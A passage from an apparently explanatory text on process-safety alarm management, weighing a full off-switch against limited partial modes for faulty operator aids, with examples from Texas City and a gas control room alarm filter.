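A simple switch is also easier to teach. Staff who rarely face a failure may not remember which of several reduced modes suits it, and they may have to choose in a hurry. A rule to switch the system off is easier to enforce too, because it leaves less room for argument than a rule to limit the system to reliable output. IEC 62682 has a separate clause on unauthorised suppression, evidently because some people are expected to silence alarms without permission even when the rules are detailed.

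The best safety argument for switching an aid off completely is that a partial mode can hide a fault. At Texas City, the faulty level indicator showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. A blank indicator would have been safer, because the operators would have known they had no reading. An aid left partly running can mislead in the same way if nobody knows how far the fault extends.

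These arguments support putting an off-switch on every aid and using it whenever the extent of a fault is unknown. They give much less support for requiring nothing else. The Pryor Trust drillers had an off-switch that was easy to use, but after they used it nobody made sure the crew did the manual checks. People can also be reluctant to switch an aid off when there is no plan for what happens next. The operator in the gas control room might well leave a doubtful filter on for hours to avoid 90 alarms an hour.

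### Limits for a partial mode

The alarm standards suggest that a partial mode is safer if it has an owner, an end time and a visible list of what is missing, and if it doesn't depend on a doubtful signal. In the gas control room, for example, if the data from one compressor station became unreliable, the filter could pass every alarm from that station and keep filtering alarms from the other stations.

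If the station produces a third of all alarms, the operator would receive its 30 alarms an hour unfiltered and about 8 from elsewhere, or one every 95 seconds. That is still too many for one person, so the written plan for this mode should include a second operator. It should also state how long the mode may last and at what alarm rate the operators must call for more help. Before anyone uses this mode, engineers need to check that the filter doesn't rely on the faulty station's readings to judge alarms from other parts of the network. If it does, the whole filter should be off until the data are reliable again.
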